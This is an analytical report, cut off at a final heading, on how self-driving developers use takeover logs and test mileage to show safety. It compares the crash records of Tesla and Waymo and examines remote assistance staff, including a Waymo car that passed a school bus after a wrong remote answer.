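In Tesla's argument, the car learns from a takeover log because the log records its mistake and what the human did instead. In World Engine, copying what humans did in rare scenes had almost no benefit, while practising in simulations of those scenes removed more than half of the failures. Zhou and colleagues' results with real disengagements also favour practice over copying. Ren and colleagues did get a benefit from training on the human corrections without simulated practice, but more than half of that benefit came from repairing the corrections. The evidence so far supports using takeovers mainly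 as starting scenes for simulated practice.

A developer may not need a recorded failure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, took ordinary scenes and searched a library of 16,000 paths for ones that stayed, on average, within a metre of the human driver's path but failed an automated safety check. They found at least one such path in 86 percent of the scenes and trained their model to avoid such paths. Its score on a set of hard scenes was 4.1 percent higher than the best comparable model's, a modest gain that required no simulated practice.

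If logs mostly supply starting scenes for simulations, supervised miles have less of an advantage, because driverless trips and manual driving can supply those scenes too. Fleet size still matters. Tesla's customers drive almost 70 times as far with FSD as Waymo's fleet does, so even a tenfold reduction in the data needed would leave Tesla with many more rare events to start from.

Takeovers also catch errors that an automated search would miss. World Engine's search looks for collisions and cars leaving the road. A driver will also take over when the car ignores an officer's signal or starts to pass a stopped school bus. Simulation may be the better place to train the car to respond correctly, but the developer might never find out about the error without the takeover.

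## How much driving it takes to show safety without a driver

A developer that wants to remove the driver has to show that the car is safe, no matter how it trained the model. The obvious evidence is a long drive in which nothing goes wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the drive was, whether the software stayed the same, and whether a human was ready to step in.

### The rule of three

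Suppose a car fails at random, λ times per mile on average. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

A clean run is unlikely if λ is high. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives λn = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a system that has driven n miles without a failure could still fail as often as once every n/3 miles on average. Huawei's post-trained model, for example, drove about 200 km in Shanghai without a disengagement, so it could still need one as often as every 67 km on average.

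By the same rule, a developer needs about 3m miles without a failure to show that a car fails less than once every m miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph. The table uses that fleet and the human averages for 2024.

| Event | Human average, miles per vehicle involved | Event-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
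|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 301,000 | 900,000 | 15 days |
| Injury crash | 1.07 million | 3.2 million | 8 weeks |
| Fatal crash | 59.2 million | 177 million | 8 years |

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate that rate, the same fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 12.5 years. This is a minimum, because one death would change the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and raise the requirement to 435 million miles.

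Measuring the death rate precisely takes far longer. If a fleet records x deaths, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A 20 percent margin therefore requires 96 deaths, which at the human death rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the 100 cars.

When Google had 55 test cars, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety". Tesla's customers now drive 275 million miles with FSD in a week and 8.8 billion in under eight months. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need 16 months to cover the first distance and 42 years to cover the second. Showing that a system meets the 700,000-mile target for critical takeovers would take 2.1 million miles without one, which Tesla's fleet drives in less than an hour and a half. Tesla has enough miles, but a human supervised nearly all of them.

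### Updates and earlier evidence

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that each mile is an independent test. Waymo's failures at closed lanes came in clusters, so the second assumption is doubtful. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a method for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. As a rough illustration, if an assessor learned only as much from ten similar miles as from one independent mile, the 275 million miles would become 2.75 billion.

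Software updates undermine the first assumption. Strictly, the mileage count restarts at zero with each new version. That seems too harsh when most of the software is unchanged, but Waymo's school-bus failures followed an update, so the old miles cannot count in full either. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that failure rates can fall over the years even though some updates make the car worse. A forecast based on the trend would miss such a setback until the new version failed. They consider reliability-growth curves, which are used to make such forecasts, useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

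They propose a Bayesian method, which starts with a belief about the car's safety and revises it as the miles come in. Suppose an assessor thinks the car may be 100 times safer than a human driver. To be cautious, the method assumes that if this is wrong, the car is only just worse than a human, the alternative that a clean record has most trouble ruling out. After n miles without a death:

new odds = old odds × e^((p − q)n)

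Here p is the human death rate per mile and q is one-hundredth of it. 95 percent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with odds of 9 to 1 needs them to rise by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. The table also shows two weaker starting beliefs, and its middle row applies the formula to a starting belief of even odds.

| Initial belief that the car is 100 times safer | Initial odds | Death-free miles needed |
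|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |

A strong initial belief reduces the required driving by 200 million miles compared with RAND's figure, but the assessor has to justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation results, the record of similar systems, and simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Waymo's independent check on planned paths might qualify. Even so, 90 percent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human is a strong claim to make before the car has driven on a public road, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how anyone could support it. After a single death, an assessor who started with the same 90 percent belief would need 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of one death per 243 million miles.

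The method can also give partial credit for miles on old software. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 percent certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

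At Waymo's pace, 19 million miles takes about five weeks and 170 million takes ten months. A company that updates its cars more often than that has to rely on other evidence, such as regression tests in simulation, to show that each version is at least as safe as the last.

### What supervised miles measure

A supervised car's crash record reflects the driver as well as the software. Tesla argues in its application for European approval that judging FSD only by how it carries out manoeuvres would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". That is a fair defence of a supervised product, but it is also a reason not to use the product's crash record as evidence that a car would be safe without a driver.

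Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD. This calculation assumes that all of these collisions came from software errors that the driver failed to correct. If drivers prevent half of the major collisions that the software would otherwise cause, the car alone would have one every 2.65 million miles. If they prevent 99 in 100, it would have one every 53,000 miles. Tesla puts the US average at one per 660,000 miles, so the same record could come from a car that, without a driver, is four times safer than average or 12 times more dangerous.

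### Tesla's comparison with the US average

Tesla's two figures imply that supervised FSD is eight times safer than the average US driver. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, claimed in July 2025 that FSD is up to ten times safer, and that the board's chair, Robyn Denholm, made the same claim that November.

The comparison defines collisions differently for FSD and for the US average. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and attributes it to FSD if the system was active at any point in the previous five seconds. For the US average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. The US count therefore includes a car with minor damage and no airbag deployment if the other car in the crash was towed.

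According to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), researchers interviewed by Reuters objected that this compares severe crashes with milder ones. They added that the average US vehicle is much older than the average Tesla and lacks newer safety features. Electrek puts the exaggeration at about threefold. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla showed the statistics to Swedish and Dutch officials. Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind them "weak and misleading" in a June letter to NHTSA.

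Tesla says the towing database is the closest match to its own major collisions, because about 72 percent of the crashes in NHTSA's broader sample involve only property damage, and the fatality database leaves out most airbag crashes. It accepts that its assumptions could bias the US average in either direction. Its own records give some support to the benchmark of 660,000 miles per major collision. Teslas without active safety features, mostly early Model S and Model X cars, had one per 850,000 miles of manual driving, which is not far from the benchmark. But that figure is based on only 189 collisions, and the owners of those cars may not be typical drivers.

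Tesla argues more convincingly that the most direct comparison is between Teslas. The table uses the company's North American data for January to October 2025. All the manually driven cars have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Miles per major collision, FSD | Miles per major collision, manual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
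| Highway | 63% | 46% | 8.5 million | 4.7 million | 1.8 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 6.9 million | 2.2 million | 3.2 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 2.6 million | 1.3 million | 2.0 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 1.7 million | 1.0 million | 1.7 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 5.0 million | 2.0 million | 2.5 |

The eightfold advantage shrinks to 2.5-fold once both groups are modern Teslas and both counts use the same definition. Part of the remaining advantage arises because owners use FSD more on highways, where everyone crashes less. If manual drivers drove the same mix of roads, the advantage would be 2.0-fold. That matches Elluswamy's claim that cars using FSD go twice as far between collisions.

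A twofold difference is still large, and with 382 FSD collisions in the data it is very unlikely to be chance. But if owners turn FSD off in bad weather or before a difficult junction, that riskier driving is counted as manual. The FSD group also includes only cars with Tesla's newer computer, while the manual group includes older ones. The data are consistent with supervised FSD being safer than manual driving in a similar car, but they don't show how safe FSD would be without a supervisor.

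On their own, the newest crash counts also don't show whether crashes became more frequent per mile. Motorhead reports that airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems rose 160 percent on highways and 186 percent elsewhere in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and concludes that safety is deteriorating. But FSD mileage also roughly tripled.

### From takeovers to crashes

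Takeovers offer a way to estimate what would happen without the supervisor:

crash rate without a driver ≈ crash rate with a driver + takeover rate × share of takeovers that prevented a crash

The first term covers crashes that the driver did not prevent. Elluswamy's test for removing the driver leaves it out. Some dangers draw no takeover because neither the car nor the driver notices them, and Zhao and colleagues note that, by luck, these often cause no harm. They enter the formula only when they cause a crash. A fleet as large as Tesla's will record enough of those crashes to measure, but a small test fleet may record none and look safer than it is.

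The last factor matters most. The volunteers reported one critical takeover per 1,750 miles with Tesla's version 14.3. At that rate, even if the first term were zero, the car alone would match the average of one police-reported crash per 301,000 miles only if fewer than one in 172 critical takeovers prevented such a crash.

### Replaying what the human prevented

Counterfactual simulation estimates that share by replaying a takeover as if the human had not acted. Waymo published an early large example. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, analysed disengagements from 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, almost all of it in 2019 with trained test drivers. The replay has four steps:

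1. Put the simulated car where the real one was just before the disengagement, with the same speed and sensor data, and let the same software version drive on for a few seconds.
2. Check whether the car's new path overlaps with anyone else's recorded path.
3. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would react, including a realistic delay before braking or swerving.
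4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step removes false crashes. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian, and the test driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind, which never had to brake in reality, hits it. If the car had really kept slowing, the driver behind would probably have braked.

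More than 99.9 percent of the disengagements led to no contact in the replay, but 27 did. The cars also had 20 actual contacts, so without test drivers there would have been 47, or 2.4 times as many as in the supervised record. Eight of the 47 were serious enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of those eight occurred only in simulation.

Schwall and colleagues call such replays "informative, but not definitive". The outcome can depend on how the other driver is assumed to react. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo vehicle's lane late at night. In the replay, the Waymo vehicle stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. A different assumption could have removed the crash from the count. Waymo also used its own reaction models, which produced a single response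 to each situation, although real drivers vary.

Ren and colleagues used a newer version of this idea in their 2026 tests on Chinese takeover logs. Their deployed model failed 29 percent of the scenes, about 50 times the share that would be acceptable for Tesla at its current takeover rate. But the selected scenes were difficult, not every failure was a crash, and the replays lacked Waymo's third step.

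Tesla has enough data for a much larger study. If it replayed 516 randomly chosen critical takeovers and none ended in a crash, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 172 critical takeovers prevents a crash. The fleet produces that many takeovers in under an hour. The result would depend on the simulator's accuracy, so Tesla would first have to show that its replays reproduce real crashes.

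Replays also start only where a human acted, so they leave out the errors drivers miss. To find those, engineers could have software search all supervised driving for dangerous errors, then check how many led to a takeover. If the software found 100 and drivers had reacted to 80, drivers would be missing about one in five. The true share would probably be higher, because the software and the drivers are both more likely to catch obvious errors.

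### A convincing case for removing the driver

Kalra and Paddock argue that test driving cannot establish safety by itself, and Schwall and colleagues say that no single method is sufficient. A convincing case would need at least the following:

- A specific software version and operating area, with tests that every update must pass before the company counts earlier miles.
- A human benchmark for the same kinds of road, using the same definition of a crash.
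- Replays of a random sample of takeovers, and a search for dangerous errors that drivers missed.
- Tests in which engineers deliberately disable sensors, computers and brakes, because a supervising driver would normally deal with such failures.
- Access to the logs for outside assessors. In their letter, the senators complained that NHTSA cannot tell whether companies' public safety claims "bear any relationship to reality".

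The company could then remove the driver from a few cars and track how often the common kinds of crash occur. If the cars had ten times the average human-driven vehicle's rate of every kind of crash, including fatal ones, the first million driverless miles would produce about 33 police-reported crashes but only a one-in-ten chance of a death. The company would almost certainly discover the problem before anyone died.

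This gives less protection against a car that rarely has minor crashes but occasionally enters a freeway work zone at full speed, because minor crashes are a poor predictor of that kind of failure. Measuring how often such failures kill people could still take hundreds of millions of miles, which the fleet can drive only after the human driver is removed.

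## The safety record of fleets that removed the driver

Waymo and Tesla both now have crash records from cars that drove with nobody on board supervising. Waymo's record is long enough to measure how often most kinds of injury crash occur, but Tesla's is less than a hundredth as long.

### How Tesla removed its safety monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Each carried a safety monitor who could step in if the car went wrong. Motorhead dates the first rides without monitors to January 22, 2026. The change was slow at first, and Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) counted just one car running without a monitor in mid-March.

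Mileage then grew quickly. On July 22, Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). On September 3, it announced one million. By then the service covered Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried monitors because California required them.

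Also on September 3, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a rider cannot take over. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, which may include supervised driving. The unsupervised total rose by about 17 percent a week between the July and September announcements, and Motorhead puts it at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. Growth of 20 percent a week would bring it to 10 million in nine more weeks, so all the miles announced in December could be unsupervised. But Tesla has published no breakdown, so it is safer to calculate crash rates from the 2 million miles.

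Privately owned Teslas are not yet allowed to drive unsupervised. Kothari notes that Tesla still calls the product in customers' cars Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now forecasts that this will change around the second quarter of 2027.

### "Zero notable incidents"

Tesla said in July that there had been "zero notable incidents" in the 380,000 miles. Even if that meant no crashes at all, by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as one per 127,000 miles. The average US vehicle has one police-reported crash per 301,000 miles, so a car that crashes more than twice as often as average could have had the same record.

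It is unclear whether Tesla used "notable" to exclude crashes that were someone else's fault, crashes without injuries, or crashes in which a remote employee was steering. Tesla cannot have meant that there were no crashes at all, because EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two federal reports, covering mid-June to mid-July, in which a human driver hit a stationary, unsupervised Tesla in Texas. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July.

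### What Tesla reported to the regulator

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, caused more than minor property damage or met another of the order's criteria. Companies do not have to report how far their cars have driven, and they can ask NHTSA to keep crash descriptions confidential. Tesla later refiled early reports with the descriptions public.

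Most of the early crashes were minor. EVwire collected 17 crash reports from July 2025 to March 2026, with an average speed of 5.9 mph, and the website Platform Aeronaut reproduces several of them. An SUV crept forward into a robotaxi waiting at a red light (*Report 13781-11507*). Another robotaxi backed into a wooden pole at 1 mph after reaching a blocked alley (*Report 13781-13645*). One scraped something at 4 mph while squeezing between a parked tow truck and a parked car (*Report 13781-13644*), and another hit a kerb with its tyre while reversing into a parking space (*Report 13781-13646*). According to the reports, a monitor was on board in the pole and kerb crashes.

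Motorhead's tally of the federal reports lists 24 driverless crashes by the end of September, including nine in August and six in September. The newsletter calls this a surge and concludes that safety got worse, but mileage was growing too. If the fleet had driven about 450,000 unsupervised miles by the end of July, it had one reported crash per 50,000 miles up to then and one per 100,000 over the next two months. With so few crashes, the apparent improvement could also be due to chance.

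Over the whole period, the driverless cars had about one reported crash per 80,000 miles. Cars with monitors on board had one per 57,000 miles, based on the 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles that Fortune (2026) reported. Removing the monitors therefore did not visibly increase the crash rate.

Fortune calculated that the monitored cars crashed about four times as often as humans by one benchmark and eight times by another. Those multiples are too high because the robotaxi count includes scrapes that a human driver would rarely report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes of self-driving cars from several companies. Its researchers judged only 22 percent of them likely to meet the standard for a police report (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

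If the same share applied to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, about five would count, or one every 370,000 miles. That is close to the human average, but with only five crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 170,000 to 1.2 million miles per crash. The share may also be higher for Tesla, because NHTSA has since stopped requiring reports of the most minor damage.

Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the driverless ones. It is probably the crash described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces a federal report from Dallas in September. The car drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders on board, one of whom said they had sought medical care. Over 2 million miles, the average US vehicle would have about two injury crashes. Human drivers in the parts of Austin where Waymo operates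 would have about six, after an adjustment for unreported crashes. Tesla's record therefore looks ordinary compared with the national average and good compared with the Austin drivers.

The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four of them happened in driverless service, at about 5 mph or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver.

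Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate further.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and crashes by city. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Phoenix accounted for 92 million, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million and Los Angeles for 67 million, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences and include crashes that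 were not Waymo's fault.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but the benchmark predicts 58, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The true reduction is very likely between 85 and 99 percent. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its safety page groups deaths with serious injuries, and many software versions drove those miles.

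Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48 percent. Front-to-rear collisions now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the vehicle ahead.

Waymo researchers published two earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues' first study found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their second, covering 56.7 million miles, also found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

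The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed, from 80 to 82 percent, while driverless mileage has grown 38-fold. Over that period Waymo refined its benchmark and expanded into new areas, which could hide some improvement. If other people's mistakes cause most of the remaining crashes, the cars may also have little left to learn. The figures do not show crash rates falling steadily as mileage grows.

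### How fair the human benchmark is

Waymo's benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. This matters because human drivers have, by Waymo's estimate, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Like the national averages, the benchmark includes drunk drivers.

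Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably understates its advantage there. The benchmark also excludes freeways, where crashes are less common per mile. If Waymo's total includes its freeway trips, the comparison overstates its advantage somewhat. Waymo also does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

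The Verge Today reports two criticisms of Waymo's safety record. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of the trillions of miles Americans drive each year. The other criticism is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it. Its pedestrian figures support this reply, because an empty car is no safer for pedestrians than an occupied one. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected.

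The objection about mileage is weak for injuries, because Waymo's record already contains enough injury crashes to estimate their rate fairly precisely. It is stronger for deaths, which are far rarer.

Another possible explanation is that Waymo's cars are new, while the average American car is old. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this using insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving the latest models. It had 88 and 86 percent fewer property damage claims, respectively. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

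IIHS counted 64 Waymo crashes likely to meet the standard for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, or one per 780,000 miles. The 68 percent reduction that Teoh and colleagues reported appears to come from this count, so it is not a separate confirmation. Waymo supplied the mileage, but the institute's researchers decided which crashes to include.

### How Waymo got to driverless service

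Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and about one year to drive the next 10 million, according to Kothari. Test drivers supervised most of that driving. Engineers built simulations from the drivers' takeovers, so Waymo was learning from takeovers long before it had a driverless service. It also reconstructed fatal human crashes and tested how well its system avoided collisions, according to Waymo (2023).

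Before carrying passengers in a new area, Waymo maps the lanes, kerbs, signs and signals in detail. Lidar helps the car locate itself on that map. People drive the cars at first. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Waymo planned to start collecting data in Tokyo in April 2025 with human-driven cars. Once the software has passed its safety review, Waymo tests cars in some cities with nobody in the front seats.

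Waymo had reached that last step in Detroit by October 2026. Tesla was testing there too, with about two dozen Cybercabs that had temporary steering wheels and human test drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*. So Tesla also uses professional drivers to test its robotaxis in a new city, despite its billions of miles of customer driving. But the Cybercab is a new vehicle, so Tesla may partly be testing the hardware.

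### The two fleets side by side

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million through June 2026 | Nearly 2 million through September 2026 |
| Driverless service area | 15 US cities by August 2026 | Six cities in Texas and Florida by September 2026 |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Mileage reporting | By city, with crash data to download | Company totals |
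| Crash reporting | Federal reports, matched to its published results | Federal reports |

Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla's single injury crash gives a rate of about 0.5, but the true rate could be from almost zero to 2.9, more than four times Waymo's. If Tesla matches Waymo's rate, it will have about 20 injury crashes after 30 million miles, which would be enough to detect a twofold difference between the companies' rates.

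Even then, the comparison would need to allow for speed, because faster crashes hurt more people. Waymo drove on freeways for part of the period, while Tesla's totals do not separate slow streets from fast roads, or one city from another. The reported crashes of both fleets tend to be mild, but that does not show how fast either fleet usually drives. In 41 percent of Waymo's crashes involving only vehicles, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

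Comparing the fleets at a similar stage is fairer to Tesla. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo reported two collisions of the kind normally reported to the police. Tesla's rate may have been around 2.6 per million miles, if the IIHS share applies to its cars. There were too few crashes to conclude from this difference that one fleet was safer.

### What this says about takeovers

Waymo and Tesla differ in their sensors, maps, test drivers, simulations and choice of streets, and comparing two fleets cannot separate the effects of so many differences. Waymo, like Tesla, has learned from takeovers, so its record is not evidence that the method fails, and Tesla cannot credit its driverless service to takeovers alone.

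The comparison still helps test two narrower claims. Krafcik called it a misconception that a company could develop a driver-assistance system until it became fully autonomous. Tesla now has cars on public roads with nobody inside to supervise them, running a modified version of the software it sells to customers. That counts against the strongest version of his claim, although Tesla has done it only in selected areas and with remote help.

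The other claim is that a huge supply of supervised miles gives Tesla an advantage. Its customers had driven about 7 billion miles with FSD when the first safety monitors left the robotaxis. Waymo had driven roughly 20 million autonomous miles when it opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Tesla had about 350 times as much driving to learn from, yet its early crash record is not clearly better than Waymo's. The extra miles may have made up for the missing lidar, or miles beyond the first few hundred million may have added little; the crash data fit both explanations.

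Tesla's driverless miles also allow a rough estimate of how many critical takeovers prevent a crash, which supervised driving cannot show. At the volunteers' rate of one critical takeover per 1,750 miles, customers would have made about 1,100 over 2 million miles. The robotaxis had 24 reported crashes over that distance, or one for every 48 expected takeovers. If about five of those crashes were serious enough for a police report, the rate is one per 220 expected takeovers, slightly better than the one per 172 that would match the average vehicle.

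This is further evidence that Elluswamy's test is stricter than necessary. But the robotaxis drive in areas that Tesla chose, and remote staff can help a car that gets stuck. A customer's car sent out alone on any road in the country would probably do worse.

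## What remote staff do and whether they can be removed

Waymo and Tesla both run cars without a human backup inside, but they still employ people to help the cars remotely. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies what their remote staff do. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The senator's office published that letter with replies from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

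### From doubt to advice

Most of the companies describe similar procedures. When a Waymo car reaches a row of toppled cones, a request goes roughly as follows:

1. The car cannot tell which lane is open, so it sends a request to the control room. It may also ask when it could confidently carry on, as an extra check.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent with the right training for that kind of problem.
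3. The car stays in charge of its own driving while it waits, and keeps working on the question. According to Waymo's letter, it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.
4. Otherwise, the agent studies the scene and answers a question or suggests a path.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or refuses it. One Waymo car put off a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride across it.
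6. The agent returns to the pool and takes a request from another car.

The exchange takes seconds on average. Motional's cars stop and propose a plan, which the remote agent can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. If remote advice doesn't solve the problem, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send a crew. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway.

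Remote staff also deal with the aftermath of crashes. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 vehicles, which adds up to about 11,760 agent-hours a week. The cars drove four million miles a week, or about 340 miles per agent-hour. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, that is about 23 moving cars per agent. Nobody could closely supervise 23 cars at once, which supports Waymo's account that agents answer requests and do not watch the traffic. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only US staff handle emergencies such as collisions.

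*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the companies' answers, including how long a signal takes to travel between car and agent. A dash means the Markey report gives no figure.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | – | – |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
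| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | – |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | – | – |
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for stopped cars | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | – |
| Zoox | No | – | 333 ms |

Waymo has a tool that lets a remote agent move a stopped car at 2 mph out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

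Delay matters most for remote driving. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. A car covers 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and 5.4 metres at 40 mph. Advice is less sensitive to delay, because the car keeps control and the agent needs seconds to read the scene anyway. An extra tenth of a second therefore makes little difference, though the report criticises Waymo for the longer delay to the Philippines. Its complaint that Waymo's agents abroad need only a local driving licence is stronger, because Waymo trains them on US road rules but has not required them to pass a US driving test.

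All seven companies declined to say how often staff help. Waymo said the figure would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and May Mobility said companies' figures would not be comparable. May Mobility's objection is reasonable, since California's disengagement reports had the same problem, but a company could still publish its own trend under a fixed definition.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

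On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car hit nobody, and five human drivers also passed the same bus.

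All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, as Waymo's did with the cyclist. It is much less able to check the reply to a factual question, which it asks because its own data leave the answer uncertain. To protect against a wrong reply, the software would have to keep the car stopped whenever its own evidence of flashing lights is strong enough, whatever the agent says.

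The senator's report raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US licence or saw outdated images. The first is unlikely because the lack of US licences concerns staff abroad. A normal network delay would not explain the error either, since four other vehicles passed the bus after the car stopped and before the agent replied. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Waymo traced its autumn 2025 school-bus violations to a software release, so remote staff did not cause every such violation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. If NHTSA's inquiry finds that many of the later violations followed wrong advice from remote staff, Waymo will need to correct its staff's procedures as well as its driving model.

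### When hundreds of cars ask at once

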